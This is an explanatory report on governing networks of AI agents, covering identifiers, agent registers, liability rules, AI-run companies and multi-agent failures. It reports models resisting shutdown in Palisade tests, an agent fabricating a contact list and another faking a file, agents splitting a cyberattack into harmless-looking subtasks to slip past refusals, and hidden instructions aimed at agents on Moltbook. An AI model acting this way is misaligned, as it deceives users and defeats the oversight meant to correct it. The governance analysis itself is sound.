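# Governing large networks of AI agents: registers, monitoring duties and enforcement across borders

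## What agent networks are and why checking each agent is not enough

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as sending messages, buying things or running code, with limited supervision. An agent network is a set of agents that affect one another's actions, whether or not anyone designed them to work together. Companies, public bodies and individuals now run agents that deal with agents run by others, sometimes in another country. Governing such a network means finding out which agents are active and who is responsible for them, watching what they do, and stopping them when they cause harm. Researchers and lawmakers have proposed registers of agents, stored logs, monitoring duties and powers to shut agents down. Many of these tools deal with agents one at a time, but some of the harms come from how agents interact.

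### Agents and the parties behind them

Most of these agents consist of a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, plus software that lets it act. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes how the two work in a loop. The model plans a step, the software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which plans again. This loop separates an agent from a chatbot that answers once and stops. An agent that fails to book one flight can try another airline, even if nobody wrote that instruction in advance.

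Suppose a software company builds a purchasing agent and sells it to a hospital. The company is the provider. The hospital is the deployer because it puts the agent to use, and it is also the principal because the agent buys gloves and syringes on its behalf. The deployer and principal can be different parties. When a bank offers customers an assistant that moves money between their accounts, the bank is the deployer and each customer is a principal. An instance is one running copy of an agent. If the hospital runs forty copies of the purchasing agent at once, it has one product and forty instances, each with its own task and record of what has happened so far.

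### How agents reach tools and one another

Agents from different companies need common message formats, much as browsers and websites do. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that connects agents to tools and data. The application that contains the model, known as the host, connects to a server, which is a program offering, for example, a calendar, a customer database or a payment function. The server lists and describes its tools. The model picks one, the host sends the request, and the server runs the tool and returns the result. The specification requires the host to get the user's explicit consent before running any tool, but the protocol cannot enforce this, so compliance depends on the host's developers. According to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), developers were downloading the protocol's software kits more than 400 million times a month by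 July 2026, a fourfold rise within the year.

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) connects agents to other agents. An agent publishes an "agent card", a structured description of what it can do and how to reach it. Another agent reads the card, sends a task and gets the result, with no person arranging the handover. Google launched the protocol in April 2025 and later donated it to the Linux Foundation, which hosts open software projects. More than 150 organisations back it, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026). Huawei uses it to let its operating system's built-in assistant hand long tasks to agents inside apps. The first stable version, from March 2026, added signed cards, which let the reader of a card check cryptographically who issued it but don't guarantee how the agent will behave.

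Agents can also influence one another without exchanging messages. Reid and colleagues retell a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several AI companies share a chat and a file system. In mid-2025, four of them were organising an event when OpenAI's o3 made up a 93-person contact list. When o3 asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Sonnet created an empty file with a plausible name. Every agent that later found the file treated it as proof that the list existed. The four agents searched for four days, even though people repeatedly told them the list did not exist. Someone who read only the agents' messages would have missed the file that kept the mistake going.

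### Three settings

The operator of the AI Village could step in, and eventually banned o3, but in other networks nobody has that power. Reid and colleagues therefore sort agent networks by the rules that all the interacting agents share. For each type of network, they examine four practices: tracing an outcome back to the agents and principals who produced it, making sure each agent acts within a mandate, keeping people able to observe and intervene, and testing whether the system is fit for use.

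The simplest setting is a single organisation that governs every agent in the network, such as a company whose help-desk agents pass requests among themselves. The organisation can give each instance its own identity, narrow permissions each time one agent delegates to another, and make sure shutting down a supervising agent also shuts down the agents it started. It also has to limit how much each human reviewer must approve, because agents produce decisions faster than people can read them, and tired reviewers start approving by reflex. The organisation can take all these measures itself, though it may not do them well.

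Oversight gets harder when several organisations that know each other connect their agents. Walmart already uses agents from the firm Pactum to negotiate with suppliers. The suppliers are represented by people for now, but they could use agents too. Neither company could then inspect the other's agent or read its logs, and neither could reverse a completed deal alone. Reid and colleagues argue that such partners need a shared agreement on obligations, liability and the handling of disputes, as well as shared technical infrastructure for identity, message formats and monitoring. They compare this to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which involves two national regulators but is routine because both work within a framework set by the International Civil Aviation Organization.

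Agents that meet on the open internet have no such framework. OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework released in January 2026, lets individuals run agents that check in to flights and deal with customer-service systems across the web, with no list of acceptable counterparties. Nobody has the authority to issue identities to every agent there, and no single operator can stop a failure that spreads from one platform to the next. The report advises deployers to assume that any counterparty may be hostile. They can restrict their own agent to a narrow job or join standards for proving identity and reputation, which are voluntary and so cover only those who adopt them. The share of tools on MCP servers with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later, so agents also increasingly depend on tools that other agents wrote.

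A deployer can move from one setting to another without noticing. For example, a company may build a customer-service agent on the assumption that customers are human, and then a customer sends an agent of their own. How common this is remains unclear. When Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026, they found mostly internal agents whose work staff could check, and narrow customer-facing agents with strict limits. Few companies were deliberately connecting agents to one another. Much of what Reid and colleagues describe for the open internet is a possibility, not a forecast. Private individuals, however, can deploy agents without a risk department's approval.

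### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) provides the most widely used vocabulary for failures in agent networks, classifying them by the agents' goals and by whether we want the agents to cooperate.

Miscoordination happens when agents share a goal and still fail to reach it. In one experiment, researchers trained one language model on American driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, which the researchers took to require pulling over to the left. When the two models shared a simulated road, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 trials, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

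Conflict is used broadly here to mean any case where agents with different goals reach a result that they could have made better for at least one of them without making it worse for the others. An AI assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town within minutes so that its user can decide later. If thousands of assistants do the same, the restaurants are fully booked but half empty in the evening, and other diners can't get a table.

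Collusion is cooperation where we want competition. Many German petrol stations adopted adaptive pricing software from 2017. In places with two competing stations, adoption raised profit margins by 28%. Hammond and colleagues read this as strong evidence that the programs had learned to keep prices high at drivers' expense. The evidence is indirect because it rests on margins rather than an observed agreement. The case matters for regulators for the same reason, since pricing programs may collude without making any agreement that a regulator could find.

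Some of these failures are likely to last longer than others. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to shrink as models get better at communicating, and the driving experiment used models that are now very old. Conflict and collusion may get worse, because a more capable agent is better at pursuing its principal's interests at other people's expense.

They also list seven risk factors, conditions that can bring about any of these failures:

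- information asymmetries, where one agent knows something that another needs and may have reason to hide it;
- network effects, where a small change in one agent or connection changes the behaviour of the whole group;
- selection pressures, where training or market competition favours agents with bad traits, such as a readiness to deceive;
- destabilising dynamics, where agents that react to one another produce feedback loops, as trading programs did in the stock market "flash crash" of 2010;
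- problems of commitment and trust, where agents cannot make promises that others believe and so lose deals that would have helped both sides;
- emergent agency, where a group acquires goals or abilities that none of its members has;
- multi-agent security, meaning the new openings for attack that connections between agents create.

### Why agents that pass alone can fail together

In the driving experiment, each model had learned a workable rule. An examiner in either country could have approved the local model, and the failure would have appeared only when the two models met. Tests of single agents miss this kind of fault because it comes from how the agents' rules combine.

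A harmful task can also be divided until no part of it looks harmful. *A Wake-Up Call for Governance of Multi-Agent AI Interactions* (Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz, 2025) cites research in which agents judged safe carried out cyberattacks by sharing out innocuous-looking subtasks among themselves. A safeguard that refuses dangerous requests is not triggered if each agent sees only a harmless fragment.

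Small errors add up too. Hammond and colleagues had a language model repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, and after each rewrite they checked whether the text still supported correct answers to ten factual questions. Accuracy fell from about 96% to below 60% by the eighth rewrite, a loss of roughly five percentage points each time. A test of a single rewrite might well have accepted a loss of that size.

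Agents are less effective at checking one another than independent people would be. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models, in which two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Agreement between two agents is weak evidence if both learned from similar data. Attacks can also spread through the connections between agents. In one simulation that Hammond and colleagues describe, a single doctored image spread harmful instructions through a network of up to a million agents, and the number of steps this took grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. If the number of affected agents doubles at each step, twenty steps are enough to reach a million.

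A regulator would struggle to test every combination of agents instead, because the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of agents. Each of *n* agents can be paired with *n* − 1 others, so counting each pair once gives *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs. Doubling the number of agents therefore roughly quadruples the number of pairs. Ten agents have 45 possible pairs, while 1,200 agents have 719,400, which would take about 500 days to test at one minute per pair. Some failures, like the search for the missing contact list, involve more than two agents, and 1,200 agents can form over 287 million groups of three.

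These figures are upper limits, because most agents in a large network never meet and many are copies of one product. If the 1,200 agents were instances of only ten products, a tester could cover every pairing of products, including each product with itself, in 55 tests. But two instances of one product may have different instructions, permissions and memories, and a pair that behaves well in its first exchange may not behave well after its fiftieth. Reid and colleagues recommend assembling the whole system in a closed test environment and letting it run over many rounds. One organisation can do this with its own agents, and partners can do it if they agree to build a shared test site. Nobody can do it for the open internet, because nobody knows which agents will take part.

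### Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened on 27 January 2026, was an early example of such a network. The site advertised 1.5 million autonomous agents. Fortune (2026) reported that the cloud security company Wiz found about 17,000 people behind them, an average of 88 agents each. Wiz also found that the site had no way to tell an AI agent from a person with a script. A later Fortune (2026) article reported that Wiz's Gal Nagli had also obtained credentials that would have let him pose as any agent on the site.

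*The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026), a longer study, collected 61 days of the site's data and identified 175,036 distinct accounts, far fewer than the advertised number, although limits on data collection may have hidden some. It could not determine whether any given account was an agent acting by itself, an agent following a person's directions, or a person typing. Owners partly shaped even genuine agents. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes how people write the files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. Some people also bypassed the site's agent verification to post spam and hidden instructions aimed at agents.

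Little was at stake on Moltbook, but the same confusion would matter a great deal among agents that spend money or control equipment. Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz contrast agents with merchant ships, whose tracking systems show others their ownership, position and past routes. Agents have no general equivalent, and they are harder to track than ships because an owner can start a thousand copies in the time it takes to register one ship. A regulator responsible for an agent network must be able to tell who is acting, what they are doing and who can stop them.

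## What counts as one agent, and who answers for it

Before anyone can register AI agents, they have to decide what counts as one agent, and when an altered or copied agent is still the same one. This is called individuation. Cars are easy to count because each has one body, and the number plate stays with that body even if the owner replaces the engine. An AI agent combines a model, instructions, a memory, access to tools and somebody's permission to act, and any of these can change or multiply while the rest stay the same. Individuation affects what a victim can find out after an agent causes harm, but it doesn't determine who should pay.

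### What an identifier can attach to

An agent identifier is a code or credential that shows others which agent they are dealing with and, in some designs, who answers for it. For example, one of the forty instances of the hospital's purchasing agent might send an order to a glove supplier.

If the identifier names the model, the supplier can look up the model's test results, but thousands of unrelated agents may run on the same model. If it names the product, the supplier knows which provider to report a defect to, but not which customer placed the order. An identifier for the instance singles out the copy that sent the order, so the supplier can check that copy's record or block it alone. An identifier for the task, like an order number, links every step towards one purchase, whichever software carried it out. An identifier for the principal's grant of authority would show that the hospital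 allowed this agent to buy gloves for up to €5,000 until Friday. Any register, whether Estonia's agent code or the tiered registration that the legal scholar Kevin Werbach proposes, has to use one of these units or combine them.

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an identifier for each instance of an AI system, meaning a user plus a history of interaction. For a chatbot, an instance is roughly one chat session. Instances of one system can behave differently, for example if an attacker hijacks one of them. The identifier has one part for the system and another for the particular instance. It comes with a system card (the developer's description of the system and its test results), a database of past incidents, and the identifiers of any instances that created this one or were created by it. An aircraft's tail number similarly leads an inspector to the repair history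 of one Boeing 747 and to facts about 747s in general.

Existing codes don't reliably identify an agent across services. An API token, the password-like string that a program uses to reach an online service, usually identifies a user or device only to that service. If a hotel and an airline each issue a token to the same agent, they can't tell from the tokens that it is the same one. Internet addresses change, and several users may share one.

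An instance identifier doesn't have to name anyone who could answer for the agent. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) treats that as a separate task called identity binding, in which someone checks the identity of a person or company and links it to the agent or its actions. The name doesn't have to be public. A trusted intermediary could hold it and disclose it for legal action, much as internet providers disclose customers' details in criminal investigations. A third component, certification, lets someone vouch for a property of the agent, such as which tools it can use. Chan and colleagues warn that certifiers can be useless or worse. The company TRUSTe sold privacy seals to websites, often without checking their policies, and sites with the seal were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it.

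*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes a way to record and verify a user's grant of authority to an agent. It builds on OpenID Connect, the login standard behind many "sign in with" buttons. The user and the agent each have a token, and the user signs a third that refers to both and states what the agent may do and until when. A shop that receives all three tokens can check that this user authorised this agent to make this kind of purchase, but it learns little about how competent the agent is.

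### Four hard cases

These choices matter most when an agent is hard to treat as a single object. The table compares them in four cases: a provider starts a thousand copies of an agent, a provider changes an agent's model but keeps its name, an agent creates helpers, and a user moves an agent's memory to another company's servers.

| Identifier attached to | A thousand copies | New model, old name | An agent creates helpers | Memory moves to another host |
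|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | All share one identifier | Identifier changes | No link between agent and helpers | No change if the new host runs the same model |
| Product | All share one identifier | No change, unless the provider numbers each version | No link if the helpers are other products | New identifier if the host offers another product |
| Instance | A thousand identifiers | The half that names the system changes | New identifiers that link back to the creator | Kept or linked if both hosts cooperate, otherwise lost |
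| Task | One identifier per task, however many copies work on it | No change | Helpers inherit the identifier | No change if the new host passes it on |
| Grant of authority | Each copy needs a grant or shares a key | No change, unless the grant names the old version | Each helper needs its own, narrower grant | Authority moves only if the key moves |

A supplier dealing with copies of an agent has to trade off blocking too much against blocking too little. If it blocks a whole model or product because one copy misbehaved, it also shuts out the other 999. If it blocks only that copy, the owner can start a fresh one with a clean record. Chan and colleagues therefore want copies that branch from a shared past to have separate identifiers linked to their common ancestor. Withdrawing the grant of authority stops every copy that relies on it, which is probably what the supplier wants if the owner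 is the problem.

A product name can stay the same when the provider swaps the model behind it. *IDs for AI Systems* requires a new system code when this happens, but relies on the provider to issue it and to keep the system's attributes current. By April 2024, OpenAI had released several new versions of GPT-4 without updating the original system card. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) offers a stricter method, in which the program's code serves as its identity and a cryptographic proof shows that this code did the work. However, many agents call a model on another company's servers, and their code-based identity would not change if that company replaced the model.

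It is also debatable whether every swap makes a new agent. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026), which examines identity under the European Union's AI Act, sets out a functional test based on what a system is for and how well it meets the requirements of that use. Under this test, two border-control systems with equal trustworthiness levels count as the same system, even if their code differs. An accident investigator needs the code fingerprint to know exactly what ran on the day. A regulator deciding whether an update requires a new approval might reasonably prefer the functional test, although the result then depends on how the regulator measures trustworthiness.

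Links between identifiers are most useful when an agent creates helpers. Chan and colleagues imagine a user who tells an agent to run telephone scams. The agent creates helpers, some of them at other deployers, and each helper makes calls. If the telephone company records every helper's identifier, police can follow the links back to the first agent and its user. Chan and colleagues admit that police could often trace the callers' internet addresses instead, so the identifiers might only save time. Police would also lose the trail at the first deployer that doesn't issue identifiers, unless the telephone company refuses calls without them.

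Links show where a helper agent came from, and a grant of authority limits what it may do. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension of the OpenID Connect login standard, requires the receiving service to check the whole chain of grants and reject any step that passes on more permission than the delegator had. For example, an agent authorized to spend €5,000 could authorize a helper to spend €500 but not €6,000.

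Agents are hardest to track when their memory is moved to another instance. If a deployer saves an instance and reloads it later, Chan and colleagues tentatively suggest keeping the old identifier, because past incidents may help explain what the reloaded agent does. But a user can also paste the text of a conversation into a new instance elsewhere, and no record will link the two. Deployers could search users' inputs for similar passages, but this is intrusive and probably only worth doing where the stakes are high. A design based on authority avoids part of the problem, since an instance with the copied memory can't act on the principal's behalf without the signing key. However, if the user stored the key in the memory, whoever holds the copy also has the authority.

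### Stolen, borrowed and missing identifiers

Before relying on an identifier, the glove supplier needs to know that nobody altered it on the way, that the stated issuer issued it, and that it belongs to the instance that presented it. Encryption and digital signatures, which browsers already use, do much to establish the first two. The third is harder to establish because an attacker can attach a genuine identifier to a different agent, as a thief might put another car's plates on a getaway vehicle. Investigators who trust identifiers too readily may then accuse an innocent user. Chan and colleagues propose binding the identifier to each output of the instance, and they advise investigators never to treat it as conclusive. Even a valid identifier is useful only if the supplier trusts the issuer to have got the facts right.

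Owners can also lend identifiers, or use an agent with a good record to buy something for an agent that lacks one. An agent that a person runs on their own computer has no deployer to issue it an identifier. Chan and colleagues suggest Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that automatically issues free security certificates to websites, as a possible model for such users, but leave the details to future work. They recommend trying identifiers where agents make large payments or contact people, and slowing down, but not shutting out, agents that don't have one.

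### Two kinds of identity

Even with a working identifier system, lawyers would still have to decide how many AI actors an incident involved. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, March 2026) illustrates the problem with a story set in 2030. A user lets an assistant speed up the home internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out cheap open-source agents, which in turn use an outside mapping service. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's routers. The logs list an agent that nobody claims, and the open-source agents no longer exist. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib argue that the law needs a two-part answer to the question of how many AI actors were involved.

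The first part is what Arbel and colleagues call thin identity, a link from each act to a human. A court can't consider whether somebody was careless until it knows whose agent acted. Banks have a similar duty to know their customers, so that investigators can trace dirty money to a person. Even people who use agents without meaning harm have a reason to obscure the link, since a traceable agent exposes them to lawsuits. Arbel and colleagues list *IDs for AI Systems* among the proposals that could provide thin identity.

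Arbel and colleagues argue that thin identity is not enough, because the human behind the agent may be abroad, dead or unable to pay. Even a careful, solvent human may have had no practical way to prevent the harm, since people delegate to an agent to avoid reviewing each decision, and the agent may make thousands. They compare this to a Walmart employee who goes on a killing spree. Suing Walmart might encourage better hiring, but the employee could most easily have prevented the deaths, so the law punishes the employee as well.

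This comparison only works if agents respond to penalties. Arbel and colleagues say that agents do, in the limited sense that a system pursuing a goal will change course when one route is penalized more heavily. Their online simulation lets readers watch language models change their choices as the legal payoffs change. The argument doesn't require agents to feel fear or be conscious.

A penalty also has to reach the right agent. If a legal system always punishes Anna, even for crimes her twin Betty commits, and Betty doesn't care about Anna, then Betty can break the law freely. If the twins instead share one goal and don't mind which of them achieves it, punishing either one fails because the other carries on, and Anna may even confess to Betty's crimes. The law would have to treat the twins as two agents in the first case and as one in the second. The boundaries between agents therefore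 have to follow their goals. Arbel and colleagues call this thick identity.

Nobody can currently draw the boundaries between agents by inspecting software. Copies of one model may share a goal or compete, and two agents can behave alike for different reasons. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems. Some models in these tests resisted being switched off, and they resisted more when the researchers told them that the computer held their only copy. This suggests that some models act as if their copies are at least partly themselves, though the test was contrived and the models are now old.

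### The A-corp

The proposed solution is the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a company that humans own and AI systems run. Like an ordinary company, it can hold property, sign contracts, and sue and be sued in its own name.

An A-corp's owners would register it, disclose their ownership and receive a unique number. They would then give an AI manager a private key, a secret code that produces digital signatures. The register would publish the matching public key, which lets anyone check a signature but not forge one. The manager could issue tokens with limited powers to other agents. In the story of the home network, one copy might be allowed to look at settings and another to spend up to $100. A bank or shop would check a token against the register in a fraction of a second and refuse any transaction outside its limits. It would not need to know how many agents were acting under the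 token, or whether they were the same agents as the day before. Any act with a valid credential would count as the A-corp's own, and it could not escape responsibility by blaming a helper.

This gives courts the link to a human. Arbel and colleagues rely on economics to get from there to thick identity. An AI manager needs money and computing power whatever its goals, and the A-corp holds both. Damages awards reduce them, so the manager has a reason to give broad powers only to agents that share its goals, and to give narrow powers to the rest and watch them. Managers will sometimes misjudge this, and their A-corps will waste their assets and fail. Over time, the surviving A-corps should behave as single agents with consistent goals, without any official having to work out what those goals are.

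American states already register companies and could add A-corps to their systems, although Arbel and colleagues see advantages in one federal register. They don't expect voluntary registration to be enough, because a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle has no chance to check its credentials beforehand, and a money launderer would prefer not to check. They would eventually require agents to present A-corp credentials for economically significant actions and require businesses to check them. Businesses that don't might, for example, be held jointly liable. A lighter version would cover only fields such as finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure. Either version depends on authorities finding unregistered agents, which is difficult. The plan is also unclear about privacy, because changes of ownership would be public, yet they say a merchant would not ordinarily learn who the owner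 is.

Software-run companies have a precedent in Wyoming and Tennessee, which recognise decentralised autonomous organisations. Members run these organisations through software on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers keep without a central authority. Arbel and colleagues like the legal idea but reject the technology, because its designers wanted it to work anonymously and without government, whereas an A-corp exists to connect acts to known people so that the state can govern them. They add that blockchains are often slow and harder to govern, and that the ordinary certificates behind secure websites can do the job. Their point about anonymity is weaker than the rest, because *Binding Agent ID* manages identities on a blockchain and still ties each agent to its operator with a biometric check. But a state that wants to correct an entry or cancel a registration has a good reason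 to keep the register itself.

### Objections to the A-corp

Critics of legal personhood for AI worry that it would help people avoid responsibility. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) warns that people could hide behind "synthetic fronts" and notes that electronic agents already trade and negotiate contracts for humans without being legal persons. With an ordinary company, a court can at least trace decisions to the people in it. Arbel and colleagues answer that A-corp owners would be on record and would get no protection for wrongs they ordered themselves. Courts could also "pierce the veil", making owners pay personally, if an A-corp had too little money for its business or served as cover for fraud.

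By default, an A-corp's owners would lose no more than they had invested. An A-corp with $1,000 could cause $1 million of damage. Arbel and colleagues expect trading partners to avoid A-corps with too little money behind them, but an injured pedestrian can't do that. A minimum capital requirement or compulsory insurance would help. Arbel and colleagues say they are open to stricter rules, including unlimited liability, if experience shows a need.

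Argentina is considering something similar. President Javier Milei sent the Senate a bill in May 2026 to create a category of company operated by AI, according to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans*, reports that each company would still need a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability. On paper, the promoter would bear more liability than the owners of an A-corp. Experts still told the news agency EFE that the bill would turn the country into a laboratory of artificial impunity, according to ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026).

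The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki has argued for banning companies run by algorithms, on the grounds that they would mostly be useful for crime and would settle wherever the rules were weakest. Arbel and colleagues reply that large countries could require registration for access to their markets and computing power. This seems plausible for agents that need American customers, but less so for agents that can do damage without them.

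The example of the twins shows a gap in the economic argument. If copies of one model ran two A-corps and shared a goal, one A-corp could take all the legal risks and go bankrupt while the other kept the assets, just as Anna might take the blame for Betty. Arbel and colleagues expect registration fees, capital costs and the inconvenience of splitting a business to discourage this, but they don't estimate whether these deterrents would outweigh the gains. Human owners also complicate the incentives, because they may take out as dividends the profits an AI manager hoped to use for its own ends. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty in a footnote. Their simulation supports the claim that models respond to payoffs, but it doesn't test whether groups of agents would organise themselves into coherent companies.

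AI safety researchers may raise a different concern, that A-corps would give money to an AI system that behaves well only until it is powerful enough not to (a "treacherous turn"). Arbel and colleagues respond that such a system would seek resources anyway, that courts can at least see and seize what an A-corp owns, and that other A-corps would have an interest in defending the legal order. They concede that A-corps can't solve the whole problem. Another objection is that AI-run companies might come to control much of the economy. Arbel and colleagues reply that governments could tax A-corps and redistribute the proceeds, and that without A-corps the gains may go to a few AI companies.

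### A wrong booking

We can use an ordinary mistake to test how much any of these designs would help a victim. Nadia, who lives in Manchester, asks her AI assistant for a refundable return flight to San José for a coffee growers' meeting. She means the capital of Costa Rica. The assistant, from an American company, hires a booking agent from a company in Singapore and passes on the dates, the city and a limit of £900, but leaves out the meeting and the word "refundable". The booking agent finds a non-refundable fare of £840 to San Jose, California. It uses a German company's payment agent, which confirms that the price is under the limit and pays. The airline refuses a refund.

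Even if every identifier in this section worked perfectly and every check succeeded, Nadia would still have the wrong ticket. She could establish which three instances took part, which companies provided them, what versions they ran and who delegated to whom. The grants of authority would show that she allowed a flight purchase of up to £900 and that nobody exceeded the limit. The payment agent could have refused the purchase if the grant had been limited to refundable fares to Costa Rica, but Nadia or the assistant would have had to think of including that restriction.

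To find out where the words were lost, Nadia needs the messages themselves, which a stored log might contain but an identifier does not. Even the full messages would not settle who was at fault. Perhaps the assistant should have asked which San José she meant, or the booking agent should have noticed that there are two. Checking destinations may not be a payment agent's job at all. *Acting with AI* (2026) suggests that courts look for the point where events departed from what the user had authorised. For the refund, that is clearly where the assistant dropped the word. The point is less clear for the city, because Nadia's request was ambiguous, the assistant removed the clue that would have resolved it, and the booking agent guessed.

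Any of the three agents might have prevented the loss by asking one good question, so each company can say that another's agent should have asked it. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) notes that tracing an outcome to the actions that caused it is hard even within one agent and is likely to be much harder across several. It cites company law as grounds for optimism, because the law holds a firm liable as a unit and courts do not have to divide responsibility among its employees. That approach would help if one company ran all three agents, but here they are run by three unrelated companies, each of which would prefer that another paid.

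A-corps would not fully resolve Nadia's case. If each agent acted for its own A-corp, Nadia would have three registered defendants with known owners, but a court would still have to divide the loss. If the booking agent used a token from an A-corp that Nadia owned, the purchase would count as her A-corp's act. The airline would then have an even stronger claim to keep the money, and her A-corp would have to recover it from the booking company.

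### Who pays for the wrong ticket

Under strict liability, a party must pay for certain kinds of harm however careful it was. If the law placed this duty on the company whose assistant Nadia used, she would have to show that the ticket was wrong and that the assistant started the purchase. The identifiers and her original request would probably be enough to get her the £840. The company could then try to recover some of it from its partners under their contracts, which gives it a reason to choose partners carefully. But it would also have to pay when only the booking agent had made a mistake, and it would pass the cost on to all its users. Lawmakers would also have to choose in advance who pays. The German payment company might be the safest source of money, but it had the least influence over the choice of city.

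Fault-based liability is fairer to careful companies, since Nadia would have to prove that a company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused her loss. But it is a poor way to recover £840, because an expert who could explain the agents' behaviour might charge more than that. In English law, negligence claims for purely financial loss also rarely succeed unless the defendant took on some responsibility towards the claimant. Nadia's best claim may therefore be in contract, against the assistant's company, unless its terms exclude one.

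The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* gives recent guidance on such claims where nobody intended the harm. According to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026), the taskforce concluded that existing law, including contract, negligence and product liability, can largely deal with AI harms without a special regime. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports that the final text adds analysis of duties that a party can't escape by giving the work to someone else. It also discusses "material contribution", a doctrine that can help a claimant who can show that a defendant's fault contributed to the harm, but not that it was the only cause. Both ideas suit a chain of agents, though courts developed them for other kinds of cases. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that, for cases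 with several AI agents, the taskforce left open how a division of risk that companies agreed in advance affects claims outside contract. This matters most to people who weren't part of that agreement, such as a stranger whom the agents harm together.

Shared liability divides a loss among several responsible parties, and it can go with either strict or fault-based rules. Suppose a court assigns 50% of Nadia's £840 loss (£420) to the assistant's company, 30% (£252) to the booking company and 20% (£168) to the payment company. Under joint and several liability, Nadia can collect the full £840 from any of them, and that company must then recover the others' shares from them. If the booking company has closed down, the remaining companies absorb its £252. Under proportionate liability, each company owes only its own share, so Nadia would lose that £252. A court might also decide that her vague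 request made her 10% responsible, which would reduce her award to £756.

The percentages are the weak point, because no identifier or log can establish the 50% figure. *Acting with AI* observes that tort law, the law of civil wrongs, has long had tools for splitting liability, but that discussions of AI have neglected them because they lacked a principled way to separate the contributions. Judges also use rough judgement to divide responsibility for car crashes, but they can draw on many earlier cases and a shared idea of what a careful driver does, whereas there is no settled idea yet of what a careful booking agent does.

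For a loss like Nadia's, the most practical approach is probably to hold the company she dealt with strictly liable, then let the companies involved claim contributions from one another. She would need little more than the facts that identifiers supply. The companies, which have contracts with one another and can afford the dispute, would argue over their shares of the loss, though each might still insist on its own country's law.

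The case for this arrangement weakens when the victim never dealt with any of the companies. *Operational Agency* (2026) describes agents on platforms such as Moltbook that pick up harmful strategies from thousands of others, so nobody can trace the harm to any one principal's choices. The victim then has no obvious first company to sue. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls it uncertain whether existing liability law can deal with AI harms, and *AI Identity* (2026) found in April that no country had created a liability framework specifically for autonomous agents. Both findings are compatible with the English taskforce's confidence in existing law, since general rules can apply to a new kind of case before anyone knows what result they will give.

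## Designs for an agent register

An identifier is of little use if nobody can look it up. An agent register is a maintained list that links identifiers to facts such as an agent's provider, principal, permissions or certification. People want such a list for three purposes: to find an agent that can do a job, to prove that the agent they have reached is the one in the entry, and to hold somebody accountable for what the agent does. A register that serves one purpose may not serve the others. For example, a telephone directory helps people find a plumber, but it doesn't prove that the person at the door is that plumber or establish who is liable for any damage.

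### A sample entry and the choices behind it

Courtney, Narajala and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)*, illustrate their design with a fictional customer-service agent. A simplified version of its record looks like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name | Acme Support Agent |
| Location | The "support" section of Acme's internet domain |
| Version | 1.5.0 |
| Functions | Looks up orders, reports the status of support tickets |
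| Protocols | A2A and MCP |
| Company | A provider number and, optionally, a Legal Entity Identifier (an international code for organisations) |
| Check at registration | Acme controls the domain |
| Optional claim | A security audit from January 2026, valid for one year |
| Valid | 5 March to 5 October 2026 |

This record covers one version of one agent at one domain, so it can't show which instance gave a customer the wrong answer. It names the company that controls the domain, which may not have built the agent. If Acme bought the agent from a software firm, the record names Acme, the deployer, but not the firm, the provider. A regulator tracing a fault that affects all of that firm's customers would want both names, but somebody has to check every extra field and keep it current.

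A company, a government or a community body could run the register, or it could run on a blockchain with no operator. Dyson, in *A critical and timely question*, favours something like the US Securities and Exchange Commission for agents that deal with the public, with outside audits. A group called ACF hopes to run a new ".agent" domain for this purpose. ICANN, which coordinates internet domain names, is taking applications for new domain endings for the first time since 2012, and community groups can avoid the usual bidding.

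If registration is voluntary, owners will register when they gain something from it, such as customers or legal protection. Owners who don't want to be traced will stay out, which is why Arbel and colleagues want credentials to be compulsory for A-corps. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, argues that law requires building the systems through which rules work, as well as writing the rules, and gives registration of autonomous agents as an example.

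Access also involves a trade-off with confidentiality. Anyone can read the log behind Acme's record, including a competitor who wants to know how often Acme changes its agent. Searches can also reveal sensitive information. If Acme's agent looks up several insolvency advisers, the directory's operator may guess that Acme is in financial trouble. Courtney and colleagues leave this problem to directory operators and encourage them to use techniques that hide who is searching or what they are looking for.

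### Limited liability as the reward for registering

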